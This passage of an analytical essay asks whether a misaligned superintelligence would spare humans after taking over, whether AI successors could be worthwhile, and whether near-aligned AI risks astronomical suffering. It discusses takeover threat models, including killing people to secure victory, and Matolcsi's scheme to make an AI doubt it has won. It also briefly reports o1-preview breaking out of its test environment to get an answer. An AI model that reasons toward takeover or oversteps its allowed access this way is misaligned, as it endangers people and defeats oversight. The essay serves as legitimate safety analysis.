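That is about 4 parts in 100,000, nearly 100,000 times as much but still tiny. Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth. A shell at Mercury's distance would therefore need a wider opening to let all of Earth's usual sunlight through, and a fixed gap there would take up about 0.7% of the shell. The AI could recover most of that sunlight by closing the gap and lighting Earth with mirrors or lamps.

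An AI might also want the Sun's matter more than its light. The Sun holds nearly all the mass within four light years, and mass limits how much computing a machine can do. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun into computers and other machinery within 10,000 years, and probably much sooner. Leaving a gap in a shell around the Sun would then not keep Earth lit. But replacing Earth's sunlight for a billion years would take about 5.5 × 10³³ joules, which an AI could get by fusing around 4 trillionths of the Sun's mass.

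An AI would lose far more by delaying its spread into space than by leaving humans a sliver of one star's energy, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of its reach for ever. An AI in a hurry could use Earth as its first factory, which would wreck the climate and kill most people, and sparing them would slow it down. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi raises this to at most one part in 100 million if alien civilisations are expanding towards us. Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), guessed that sparing humans would delay an AI by more like a month than a year. He put the total loss at between a billionth and a trillionth of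 its resources.

### Why a low price may not save anyone

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that nobody buys a thing merely because it is cheap. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, but Arnault will not send $77 to everyone who asks. He could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one, but being rich does not make him want it.

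Yudkowsky was answering people who think even an unaligned superintelligence would be safe because the solar system is large. He adds that if engineers could make an AI care about humans, the solar system would not need to be large. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The analogy counts against that claim but shows nothing more. Rich people do give much larger shares of their wealth to causes they care about only slightly, so whether the AI would spare humanity depends on whether it cares about humans even slightly.

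Yudkowsky also explains why an AI would want all the sunlight rather than settle for a few gigawatts. He argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1-preview discovered that the computer it was meant to break into had failed to start. It got into the system running the test, launched a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were even more persistent. But persistence at a task is weaker evidence of a lasting desire for resources. Yudkowsky's deeper argument is that an AI with a hundred messy goals would want all the sunlight if even one of them could always be furthered by a little more energy.

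Soares gives several reasons an indifferent AI would have to kill people. One is that it could burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked, that burning a square metre of it releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, all life on Earth stores about ten days of the sunlight Earth receives, an amount of energy the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. The AI would therefore want this fuel mainly to get started faster, which Soares thinks could let it reach more galaxies. He also expects the planet to freeze once the AI encloses or dismantles the Sun, whatever it does about the people. Finally, people who have built one superintelligence might build a rival to it, so killing them could be easier than watching them indefinitely.

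Christiano thinks that last reason is weak for a very powerful AI, which could make humans almost harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He accepts that an AI with no concern for humans might kill everyone as a side effect. But he objects that the gains from killing are so small that even a tiny preference for or against it would outweigh them, and that Soares's post barely discusses whether the AI would have such a preference.

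### Whether an AI would care even slightly

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing strangers they hardly care about, and to respect gods most of them do not believe in. He guesses that humans would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources to let weaker creatures live as those creatures want.

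He sees several ways a language model might end up similar. Developers train it to imitate people, who are sometimes kind, and then reward it for behaviour that people like. Its preferences will probably be a messy collection rather than a single clear goal, so one of them is more likely to favour humans. Training would also hardly select against a preference that uses only a trillionth of the model's resources. He is not confident, and could see the chance of such concern being 50%, but not as low as 10%.

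Evolution made people kind while they were too simple to work out when kindness did not benefit them. The counterargument Christiano took most seriously is that developers keep training a model as it becomes cleverer, so they might train the kindness out again. He replied that this would happen only if kindness put the model at a disadvantage in training.

Soares's main objection is that an AI could care slightly about humans without wanting to keep us as we are. People who want to preserve nature might still change it, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI that valued something about humans might build an improved copy and dispose of the originals. Or it might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful wishers would survive. He noted that a baby has preferences, but it is not obvious that satisfying them would include letting it grow up. He thinks there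 are very many ways to care about weaker creatures, and that hardly any, pursued to the limit, would give humans a life they would recognise as good.

Christiano thought this made helping people sound harder than it is. He argued that someone who wants to help a group will normally try something else after learning that the group considers the proposed help no better than murder. In response, Soares said he now found it somewhat more plausible that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

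This argument is about the motives of a system that nobody has built. The considerate behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about those motives, because they behave that way under training and without much power. Whether developers can deliberately instil concern for humanity is a separate problem.

### Deaths during a takeover and deaths afterwards

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He counted as dead anyone whom an AI had changed beyond recognition without their consent. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

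| Cause of death | Chance of many deaths | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or remake them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |

A slight concern for humans would mainly reduce deaths from industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would pay them to. He gives a 20% chance that this motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that it exists and works. He then raises his estimate slightly because the AIs might care a good deal, or might not want rapid growth.

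An AI with a small motive to spare humanity might still not do so. An impatient AI might count a month's delay as a large loss. Several AIs might be competing so hard that none could leave Earth alone without falling behind. Or the AI might never act on the motive, as human organisations often neglect small, cheap priorities unrelated to the rest of their work.

Sparing people would require a much larger sacrifice during a takeover than after one. An AI that has not yet won could kill people to make winning more likely, or carry out threats to make governments back down. If killing a billion people raised its chance of success by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up about 1% of everything it hoped to gain. That is ten million times the billionth it would give up by sparing humanity after winning, and a faint preference for sparing people would not outweigh it. A stronger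 AI might not need to kill anyone, so Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs that take over are relatively weak. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover. Gaining a few days would make almost no difference to the AIs as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share of the resources. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

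Other estimates vary widely. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. In 2023 Greenblatt thought an AI that took over would be 50% likely to kill more than 99% of people, and he later reduced this to about 20%. A reader of his 2025 notes shared many of his intuitions but could not give more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would have a slight reason to spare anyone. Greenblatt put that chance at 85%. Replacing his figure with 15% would cut the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70% to 12%. Most of the disagreement over deaths after a takeover therefore comes from this one probability, which nobody can measure.

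### Why humans could not simply pay

Some people hope that humans could trade with a superintelligence, citing David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which a country can gain from trading with one that is worse at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it needs 25 hours instead of 26, and Sylvania needs 45 instead of 50.

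The arithmetic assumes that both countries survive whether or not they trade. It does not show that the weaker one can earn enough to pay for its own land and food. When cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but many no longer earned enough to cover their hay and ended up in glue factories. A superintelligence could almost certainly make more from the sunlight humans use than humans could offer in exchange for it. Soares adds that it could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. Humans might have something to sell to an early misaligned AI that still needed their help, but they would have very little to sell once it had taken over.

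### Rewards from other civilisations

An AI that expected to meet aliens might keep some humans, or detailed scans of their brains, in case an alien civilisation wanted to buy them. Soares accepts that this is plausible but does not regard it as survival in the ordinary sense. He notes that people who ask why an AI would kill them are rarely thinking of life in an alien zoo.

A stranger version of the trade argument involves parties who can never communicate. In acausal trade, each party works out what the other would do, and does the other a favour because it predicts that the favour will be returned. A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, is based on the premise that an AI's choice is evidence about what similar minds far away will choose. If the AI is generous to creatures that others care about, it can expect more of those others to be generous in return. Christiano thinks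 such reasoning could be enough to produce the tiny amount of concern needed to spare humanity. Soares has said that it seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

Some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating with anyone who reasons as you do, even in a one-off encounter. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues that people wrongly conclude from this that agents who follow these theories are friendly. In his parable, someone offers such an agent two boxes, one containing $1 million and the other $1,000. The decision to fill the first box has already been made, so the agent takes both, because holding back would gain it nothing. Likewise, an AI that wants paperclips cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips. Anyone who hopes that decision theory will save humanity therefore has to explain who would give the AI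 something it wants in return, and what that would be.

### Making the AI doubt that it has really won

Matolcsi tried to answer that. His proposal, which develops an idea that goes back at least to a message-board post of 2007, has humans who succeed at alignment rescue those who fail:

1. A successful civilisation runs many simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligence, and makes them good enough to fool a newly powerful AI.
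2. When a misaligned AI takes over inside one of them, the civilisation watches what it does.
3. If the AI blocks other dangerous AIs, leaves humans free and binds itself and its successors never to harm them, the civilisation ends the simulation and gives it ten real planets.
4. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before binding itself, it gets at most a server to run on.
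5. An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell which situation it is in, so it spares people in case the reward is real.

Suppose the AI thinks it has probability *s* of being in such a simulation. By behaving well, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. An AI that values each planet equally should behave well when 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above about 9%.

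The bet works only if successful civilisations can afford it. Suppose a fraction *q* of civilisations like ours succeed, and sparing humans costs each AI that really takes over a share *c* of its resources. For the bet to be worth taking, each successful civilisation must spend more than this in total:

*c* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

The number of simulations cancels out, because running more makes each reward more likely but also divides the budget. The table sets *c* to one part in 100 million, Matolcsi's upper limit for a year's delay.

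| Civilisations that succeed | Minimum spending by each successful one |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 parts in 100 million |
| 1% | About one part in a million |
| One in a million | 1% of everything |
| One in 100 million | Everything |

Soares doubts that the fraction of histories in which humanity succeeds is high enough. A 20% estimate of humanity's chances may only reflect ignorance about an outcome that is already almost settled, in which case nearly all histories that start from the present end the same way. If success required winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the odds would be about one in 4 × 10²², and the survivors could hardly buy a single star for humans in the failed histories with all they owned. Matolcsi replies that the AI should also count histories that diverged from ours 200 years ago, not only those that diverge today. The simulators could also simulate civilisations less competent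 than ours, so an AI could not infer from human incompetence that its world was real.

Soares also suspects that successful humans would have better uses for the resources. Matolcsi answers that a small minority could provide them, and he has promised to contribute himself. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI might read it and take the possibility seriously. He agrees with Soares that humans cannot obtain half the universe this way or frighten an AI with threats of torture. He asks only for one planet.

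Matolcsi acknowledges that the plan could fail in many other ways. The AI might imagine so many possible simulators with different wishes that it ignores them all. It might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward, or want something that no decent civilisation would give it. To bind its successors, it would have to solve an alignment problem of its own. And the prospect of ten planets would not stop it from using weapons of mass destruction if they made victory more likely. Matolcsi concludes that people should stop claiming more than an 80% chance that the AI would kill literally everyone. That seems fair to me, because a superintelligence might well reason in this way. But no government or company could treat the argument as a safety measure, since nobody can test it on the kind of AI it is meant to persuade.

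### What people could do differently now

Greenblatt does not think people's plans should depend much on whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. His average estimate is that half would die, so even a 10% chance of takeover would mean 400 million expected deaths, and the survivors would have lost control of their future, probably for good. Christiano thinks the risk is unacceptable whether the chance of billions of deaths is 10%, 50% or 90%. So for most people, the argument that a superintelligence would spare humanity is a poor reason to stop opposing its construction.

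The exception is someone who wants AI soon for their own sake. Suppose a halt would add 10 percentage points to their chance of dying of a disease that AI could have cured. If they count only their own survival and a takeover would kill everyone, they should prefer the halt when the chance of takeover is above 10%. If a takeover would kill half of people, the threshold rises to 20%. Many pessimists put the chance well above both figures, but someone who puts it at 15% should prefer the halt only in the first case.

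The uncertainty also matters for what pessimists say in public. One commenter told Soares that announcing near-certain death, when the odds might be closer to a coin toss, was like climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares replied that in nearly all the futures he could imagine after a takeover, humanity first went through something he would call death. Christiano advises against raising the estimated chance of death from 50% to 100%, because doing so adds little to the case against building the AI and draws pessimists into arguments in which they look unreasonable.

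Matolcsi's promise takes no resources to make today, but it could have a bad side effect if AIs came to expect a reward for a merciful takeover. He therefore adds that any AI letting humans align it should receive at least as much. Another commenter disliked all such hopes because a rescue by aliens or distant descendants hardly depends on what people do now.

People have more influence over deaths during the takeover. Greenblatt mentions that a rogue AI might find a pandemic useful, and that measures that fail to prevent a takeover could still reduce the number of people who die during it. Better defences against engineered diseases would save lives in such a pandemic whatever the AI thought of humans, and would also help against human attackers.

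## Whether AI successors could be made worth having

Even an AI that spared Earth would decide what happened in the rest of the reachable universe. Some people who fear a takeover therefore ask whether humanity could at least influence what kind of AI takes control. They argue that if people are going to lose control anyway, it would be better to lose it to a good successor, meaning an AI or a civilisation of AIs whose existence is good in itself.

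In 2018, Paul Christiano considered whether AI successors could be worth having. He thought aligning AI was by far the most likely way to reach a good future and that a good successor was only a backup. If he had to guess, he said, the value unaligned AIs might create for themselves would be about 25% of what humanity would lose by failing to align them, but more thought might move that figure to zero or above 90%.

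By his demanding definition, an AI was a good successor only if handing it the world was better than a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to be more than 90% as good as an aligned AI.

### Wanting a successor and settling for one

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if engineers could build beings that had much better lives than ours and used fewer resources, we should let them have the planet, even if humanity were in no danger. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves slightly by leaving later generations a much worse world, even though a different choice would mean that different people were born. Shiller sees no clear line between a duty not to do this and a duty to make their world much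 better when we would lose little by it. He argues that human lives fall far short of the best possible ones because people age, fall ill and treat one another cruelly.

He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would dwindle over generations, and a token number of people could remain for the sake of diversity. He answers the objection that medicine could perfect humans instead by arguing that starting from scratch would probably be easier than repairing an evolved body that was not designed for repair.

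None of this supports building a misaligned AI. Shiller assumes that engineers can choose the traits of artificial minds and leave out human vices, and that living people would lose little. Pessimists doubt both assumptions.

Dan Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, popularised the phrase "worthy successor", which he discusses in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. His podcast, The Trajectory, explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Its guests do not all share his view. The cosmologist Martin Rees thinks humans should step aside if AIs are conscious, according to The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*. Joe Carlsmith instead hopes for a successor that does not replace humanity, a civilisation that becomes wiser by using AI as a tool. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues only that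 making such beings could give human lives more meaning, partly because something like human life would continue after we die.

*Why I am not a successionist* accepts that a worthy successor is worth attempting only as a backup, if extinction is nearly inevitable. It rejects choosing a successor because it would be "better" than us. It compares this kind of replacement to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat, only for the llamas to become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. It contrasts this with our own evolution from apes, in which the apes' descendants inherited the world.

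In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden also treats influencing misaligned AI as a backup. He considers every such scheme significantly worse than building AI that is aligned and accepts correction.

### What would make a successor valuable

Most accounts start with consciousness, because it is hard to see how a universe could be good if nobody in it experienced anything. Welfare matters too, since a conscious successor could be miserable. Shiller adds the capacity for love, creativity and philosophical or religious insight.

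Christiano warned against confusing whether people owe an AI moral concern with whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* compares AIs with animals, which many people think deserve concern because they can suffer. But opposing factory farming doesn't give someone a reason to want pigs to run the galaxy. Christiano's own example was an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space pursuing some strange goal descended from profit. People might owe it decent treatment even though its success could be worthless.

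A successor's own projects therefore matter a lot. Christiano doubted that much value would arise as a by-product. If an AI wants certain objects to exist and they happen to be conscious, nothing is working to make their experiences good.

A cooperative successor could be better than an uncooperative one even if its own projects were worthless. Finnveden points out that some alien civilisations may share many of our values, and an AI that bargained with them would leave them better off than one that fought. He would like AIs to have goals with diminishing returns, so that each extra galaxy matters less to them and they lose little by sharing. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (2024) calls preferences that are easy to satisfy "unfussy". But it notes that while distant civilisations could do little to frustrate an AI that cared only about its own surroundings,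 they would also have little to offer it in a trade.

One reader of Christiano's proposal argued that if valuable alien life would otherwise arise within our reach, an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than humanity destroying itself in a nuclear war.

A successor might also share some human values. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that much of the belief that unaligned AIs would create little value comes from a stereotype of them as paperclip maximisers with random or alien preferences. The stereotype may be wrong for AIs that learn from human writing, but it would still be unclear which human values would survive training and whether those would be the good ones.

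### Consciousness without a test

Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. Language models learn from people's writing about their own inner lives, and developers then shape how the models talk about themselves, so a model's report that it has feelings is weak evidence about whether it does.

Shiller argues that if artificial parts performed the functions of neurons and the resulting creature behaved as we do, we would have much the same reason to think it conscious as we have for other animals. This argument is most persuasive for a machine that copies the brain's processing, and the AI that takes over may not do that. Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether such a creature is conscious, but says these doubts don't affect his moral question because people might one day learn enough to resolve them.

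Doubt about consciousness is more damaging for a pessimist with only a few years to plan. If a successor is worth nothing unless it is conscious, then one otherwise as good as an aligned AI would meet Christiano's 90% standard only for someone at least 90% sure it was conscious. At 50% confidence, its expected value would be half that of an aligned AI. That could still be far better than a takeover by something certain to be worthless, so the doubt counts much more strongly against choosing a successor than against improving one that will take over regardless.

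Developers could also make the problem worse by training AIs to seem sympathetic. Christiano imagined a PepsiCo-like AI that was better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubted its moral value looked like a monster.

### How much a small difference in values would cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a mind with almost all human values could still create a worthless future. His best-known example is boredom. A civilisation that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. Optimisation makes a missing value more damaging, because a powerful AI moves resources towards whatever it values and leaves none for anything else.

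The loss depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten equally important parts and the successor cares about nine. If their values add up, the future keeps 90% of its value and just meets Christiano's standard. If they multiply, so that each part is worthless without the others, the future keeps none. Real values probably lie somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

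Taken at full strength, the argument also applies to most human futures. People disagree about what matters, and many would probably still disagree after centuries of reflection. If every small difference in values were ruinous, each of us would have to regard a universe run on a neighbour's values as nearly worthless. One reader of Christiano's proposal accepted something close to this about our descendants, seeing little reason to think their values in a million years would seem less ridiculous to him than paperclip maximisation. Another answered that a caveman would be horrified that we had lost our caves and campfires, until he learned that houses are better shelter.

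Most people do not regard every stranger's values as disastrous, which suggests that value can survive some variation. But humans share bodies, emotions and a long evolutionary history, and an AI might differ from humans in ways that matter much more. Human societies also divide power, so nobody gets to push one set of values to its limit. The fragility argument therefore applies most strongly to a single AI that maximises one goal, and less strongly to a population of AIs with varied projects and easily satisfied preferences, which would be more likely to include something good.

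Variety also matters to people who like the idea of improved beings. A reader of *Alignment and succession* imagined a forest without biting insects, where wolves never attacked people. The reader would be elated if it existed somewhere but would not want it to replace every forest on Earth.

Carlsmith's hope for a civilisation that grows wiser avoids part of the problem, because such a civilisation could notice and correct mistakes in its values. But it would already need to care about getting its values right. Christiano gives a similar reason for preferring aligned AI to any successor: people who keep control can think for longer and still hand over power later.

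### Christiano's test

Christiano argued that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, using a thought experiment that he called insane and hopelessly impractical. In his version the "AIs" are simulated aliens:

1. People simulate a world like Earth, restarting it until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation. They give its inhabitants a convincing sky and fossil record, so that the inhabitants believe they evolved naturally.
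2. They stop the simulation when the civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours and is about to face the same choice about AI.
3. They work out what it would do. A cooperative civilisation would give power to a simulated civilisation of its own instead of accepting a serious risk of extinction, but only if that civilisation passed the same test.
4. If the civilisation is cooperative, people show it the real world and hand over control. If not, they keep control and try another.

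The simulated civilisation could be more powerful than ours despite its less advanced technology, because it might run about 1,000 times faster. Christiano also thought it would find alignment easier, since its members could think nearly as fast as any AI they built.

Christiano's moral reason for empowering it was the golden rule. The aliens are in the same position as we are, and we would want them to trust us if they held the power. This argument depends on the two sides being alike, though he doubted that small differences, such as planets 10% smaller than real ones, mattered. The case for this symmetry is much weaker for a language model from a company's training run.

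Cooperativeness might also be a poor guide to a civilisation's other values. It could be scrupulously fair to others and still fill its own galaxies with something worthless. Under the golden rule, people should consider the aliens' interests, but that does not settle whether one generation may give away everyone else's future.

The decision-theoretic reason appeals to self-interest. If every civilisation followed the policy, each would give up its home and receive another, which Christiano thought better than each taking a 10% risk of extinction. A civilisation may also be in someone's simulation, like the AI in Matolcsi's proposal, and would get out by cooperating.

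Let *s* be the probability of being in such a test, *g* the chance that alignment would succeed, and *w* the value people place on the aliens' future, with an aligned AI worth 1. Suppose a civilisation that fails the test gets nothing and one that passes gets a future worth 1. Cooperation is then the better bet when

s + (1 − s) × w > (1 − s) × g

With Christiano's 90% for *g* and an alien future worth half as much as our own, *s* would have to exceed about 29% for cooperation to be worthwhile. For a pessimist who gives alignment a 20% chance, *s* would have to exceed 17% even if the alien future were worth nothing. If the alien future were worth half as much as our own, the pessimist should cooperate even with no chance of being in a test.

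The weak point is step 3. Christiano acknowledged that the case depends on how well simulators can judge intentions, and on whether a civilisation could appear cooperative and then defect. A commenter added that a civilisation running large simulations needs more computing power than any it can simulate perfectly, so perfect simulation could only pass control to smaller civilisations. Avoiding this would require predicting what aliens would do, which might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that the simulators could probe the behaviour of many individuals and groups under different conditions without running a population above about 100,000. If only one civilisation in ten cooperated, the search would take ten times the resources.

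Finnveden thinks the idea may have merit but calls it "incredibly complicated". The idea also assumes that people still have the power to choose. Developers in a race would not stop to rerun evolution, and an AI that had seized power would not wait for them to examine it. A shortcut using current models would be unreliable because their internet training data may include descriptions of the test, which could let them produce the answer that passes.

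### Giving human values to an AI that will not obey

Another approach is to make AIs value some of what humans value. Finnveden is "somewhat skeptical" because human values are complex, and he cannot see how people could instil a large share of them if they lacked the skill to make an AI safe or willing to accept correction.

There are good reasons to agree with him. An obedient AI can ask people what they want, but an AI that acts well without asking must have human values itself. Also, if nobody can tell whether a model will stay obedient once it has the power to disobey, nobody can tell whether it will stay kind either.

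But obedience may be unusually hard to preserve. An AI that wants almost anything else has a reason to stop obeying when people get in its way, whereas an AI that values friendship or beauty has a reason to keep valuing them. Parents often pass on much of what they care about to children who no longer obey them as adults, although shared human biology helps. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* suggests that some morally good properties might be about as easy to train as obedience, and that developers could try many crude interventions in the hope that one works. Finnveden agrees that developers might be able to instill simpler traits, such as some desire for humans to do well by their own lights, even if they cannot instill full human values.

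His doubt therefore seems right about human values as a whole but less convincing about single traits. If value is fragile, this is a problem for the backup plan, because the traits simple enough to instil may be worth little by themselves. Cooperativeness is a partial exception, since a cooperative AI can help others pursue their own values without sharing them.

### Whether the idea weakens resistance

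Talk of good successors could help a company that expects to lose control of its AI excuse the loss by telling itself that the AI deserves to win. Christiano was "a bit scared" of the subject because it seemed to let people hope for the best without justification. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of the AI safety community endorses replacement by a sufficiently aligned AI, but this is its author's impression. Nobody has measured whether such ideas make people less willing to prevent a takeover.

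As a rough calculation, suppose that an aligned AI is worth 1, that the expected successor is worth 0, and that work on successors could raise that to 0.1. For someone who puts the chance of takeover at 80%, the work adds 0.08 in expected value. Advocacy would cancel this gain if it raised the chance of takeover to about 89%. For someone who starts at 10%, a rise to about 11% would be enough. The calculation leaves out the harm to living people, so the real margins are narrower.

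A pessimist can therefore reasonably support research on the traits of AIs that might take over, while remaining wary of telling the public or company leaders that a takeover could turn out well. The research needs only a few people, and none of them has to welcome a takeover.

People who want AI successors also have reasons to support a halt. Shiller's argument works only if engineers can choose an artificial mind's traits and know that its life would be good, and Rees's depends on whether AIs are conscious. A Forethought essay on deliberately handing important moral decisions to AI lists misalignment, power grabs and the permanent lock-in of mistakes among the risks. More time would help with all of these problems, and a race to superintelligence would leave very little.

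## Whether an almost aligned AI could be worse than extinction

Teaching a few human values to an AI that will take over anyway could backfire, because an AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way might do more harm than one that does not care at all. People who work on s-risks use the term "near miss" for an almost aligned AI that acts on human concerns but gets something important wrong. The problem also affects best-effort alignment, which moves AIs closer to human values without much hope of fully aligning them.

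### Why caring could be worse than indifference

Brian Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that an indifferent AI might kill everyone for their matter and energy, but would have little reason to keep suffering beings in existence afterwards. An AI whose goals reflected human concerns might fill the galaxies with people, or something like people, and it would repeat any mistake about their lives everywhere. He finds it plausible that many almost aligned AIs would cause much more suffering than an AI whose only goal was making paperclips.

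The number of suffering minds could be enormous. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those lived in torment, that would be ten trillion minds, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. They also cite a study in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed rated some conditions, such as relying on a feeding tube, as worse than death. Although the patients were judging hypothetical conditions, the study suggests that many people think a life can be worse than not living at all.

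An indifferent AI might still cause suffering. Pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour, so the AI might build workers that feel pain if such workers did the job best. It might also simulate conscious people to learn how people behave, or rerun the evolution of life on Earth with all its suffering. How much this matters depends on how simple a system can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

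Tomasik is unsure whether near misses are worse overall. An AI that had learned most human values might at least avoid simulating the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while an indifferent AI would have no such inhibition. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created very few conscious minds.

### Distorted values, cruel owners and threats

An AI could leave out or distort a value. In one of Tomasik's examples, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but it has a slightly wrong idea of a happy mind and creates vast numbers of beings with severe mental illness. An AI that learned values from the human record might also give too much weight to old values. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they considered worse than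 the pain.

An AI might also learn to care only about humans, and it could do so while being faithful to the values many people hold. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, mostly without any wish to be cruel. A commenter on *The case against AI alignment* argues that if an aligned AI didn't care about someone, it would serve whoever wanted to exploit them.

A successfully aligned AI could also serve a cruel person. Sotala and Gloor imagine developers who tell an AI to give everyone alive a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, there would be about 8,000 such places. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on preventing s-risks, reports a hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable cause of s-risks is advanced technology used by agents willing to cause massive suffering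 in pursuit of their goals. Its *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* adds that the research is recent and may identify other causes. A tyrant cannot use an AI that nobody can control, so better alignment increases this risk unless something also limits who can give the AI orders.

An AI that cares about suffering also gives its rivals something to threaten, a danger that belongs with conflict between AIs.

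Tomasik points out that near misses already happen when people try to pass on their values. In his example, an animal advocate persuades a woman to care about animals. She concludes that wild nature is full of misery and campaigns to shrink it, which horrifies the advocate. By the advocate's values, she would have done less harm if she had taken up an unrelated hobby such as stamp collecting.

### A sign error in a real training run

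A sign error, which makes a system pursue the exact opposite of its intended goal, is the clearest kind of near miss. People make similar mistakes in writing. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff called a hackers' email "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate", and the hackers got into the account of John Podesta, the campaign chairman. Tomasik notes that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

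In 2019 a team at OpenAI, which included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, made such an error while training a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. The team used reinforcement learning from human feedback, asking labellers to choose the happiest of four continuations, and penalised the model for drifting too far from natural text. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the ideal result of this process is a model that writes each continuation with a probability proportional to

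ρ × e^(r/β)

Here ρ is the original model's probability of writing that continuation, r is the reward (an estimate of how much the labellers would like it), and β is the strength of the penalty. If r/β is 2 for a cheerful continuation, training multiplies its probability relative to that of a continuation with zero reward by about seven.

One night a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural text. The cheerful continuation was now about seven times less likely, and whatever the labellers disliked most got the biggest boost. The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

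The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It suggests giving labellers a way to stop a training run, like the cord workers on a Toyota production line can pull.

The error hurt nobody, and a simple check would have caught it. But it shows that a bug can reverse a system's aim without making it less competent, and that a precise description of what people want can also serve as a precise description of what they hate.

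More recent experiments show that small changes can have broad effects. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a *Nature* paper in which training models to write insecure code led them to give malicious advice and claim that AIs should enslave humans, in as many as 50% of cases. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training only on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. These models behaved inconsistently and were far from maximally bad, so they are weaker analogues of a sign error.

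### Designing systems far from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) wants developers to choose AI designs that no small error could turn into a "hyperexistential" AI, meaning one whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that tries to maximise an exact description of human values, V, would not be such a design, because changing a single sign would make it try to maximise −V.

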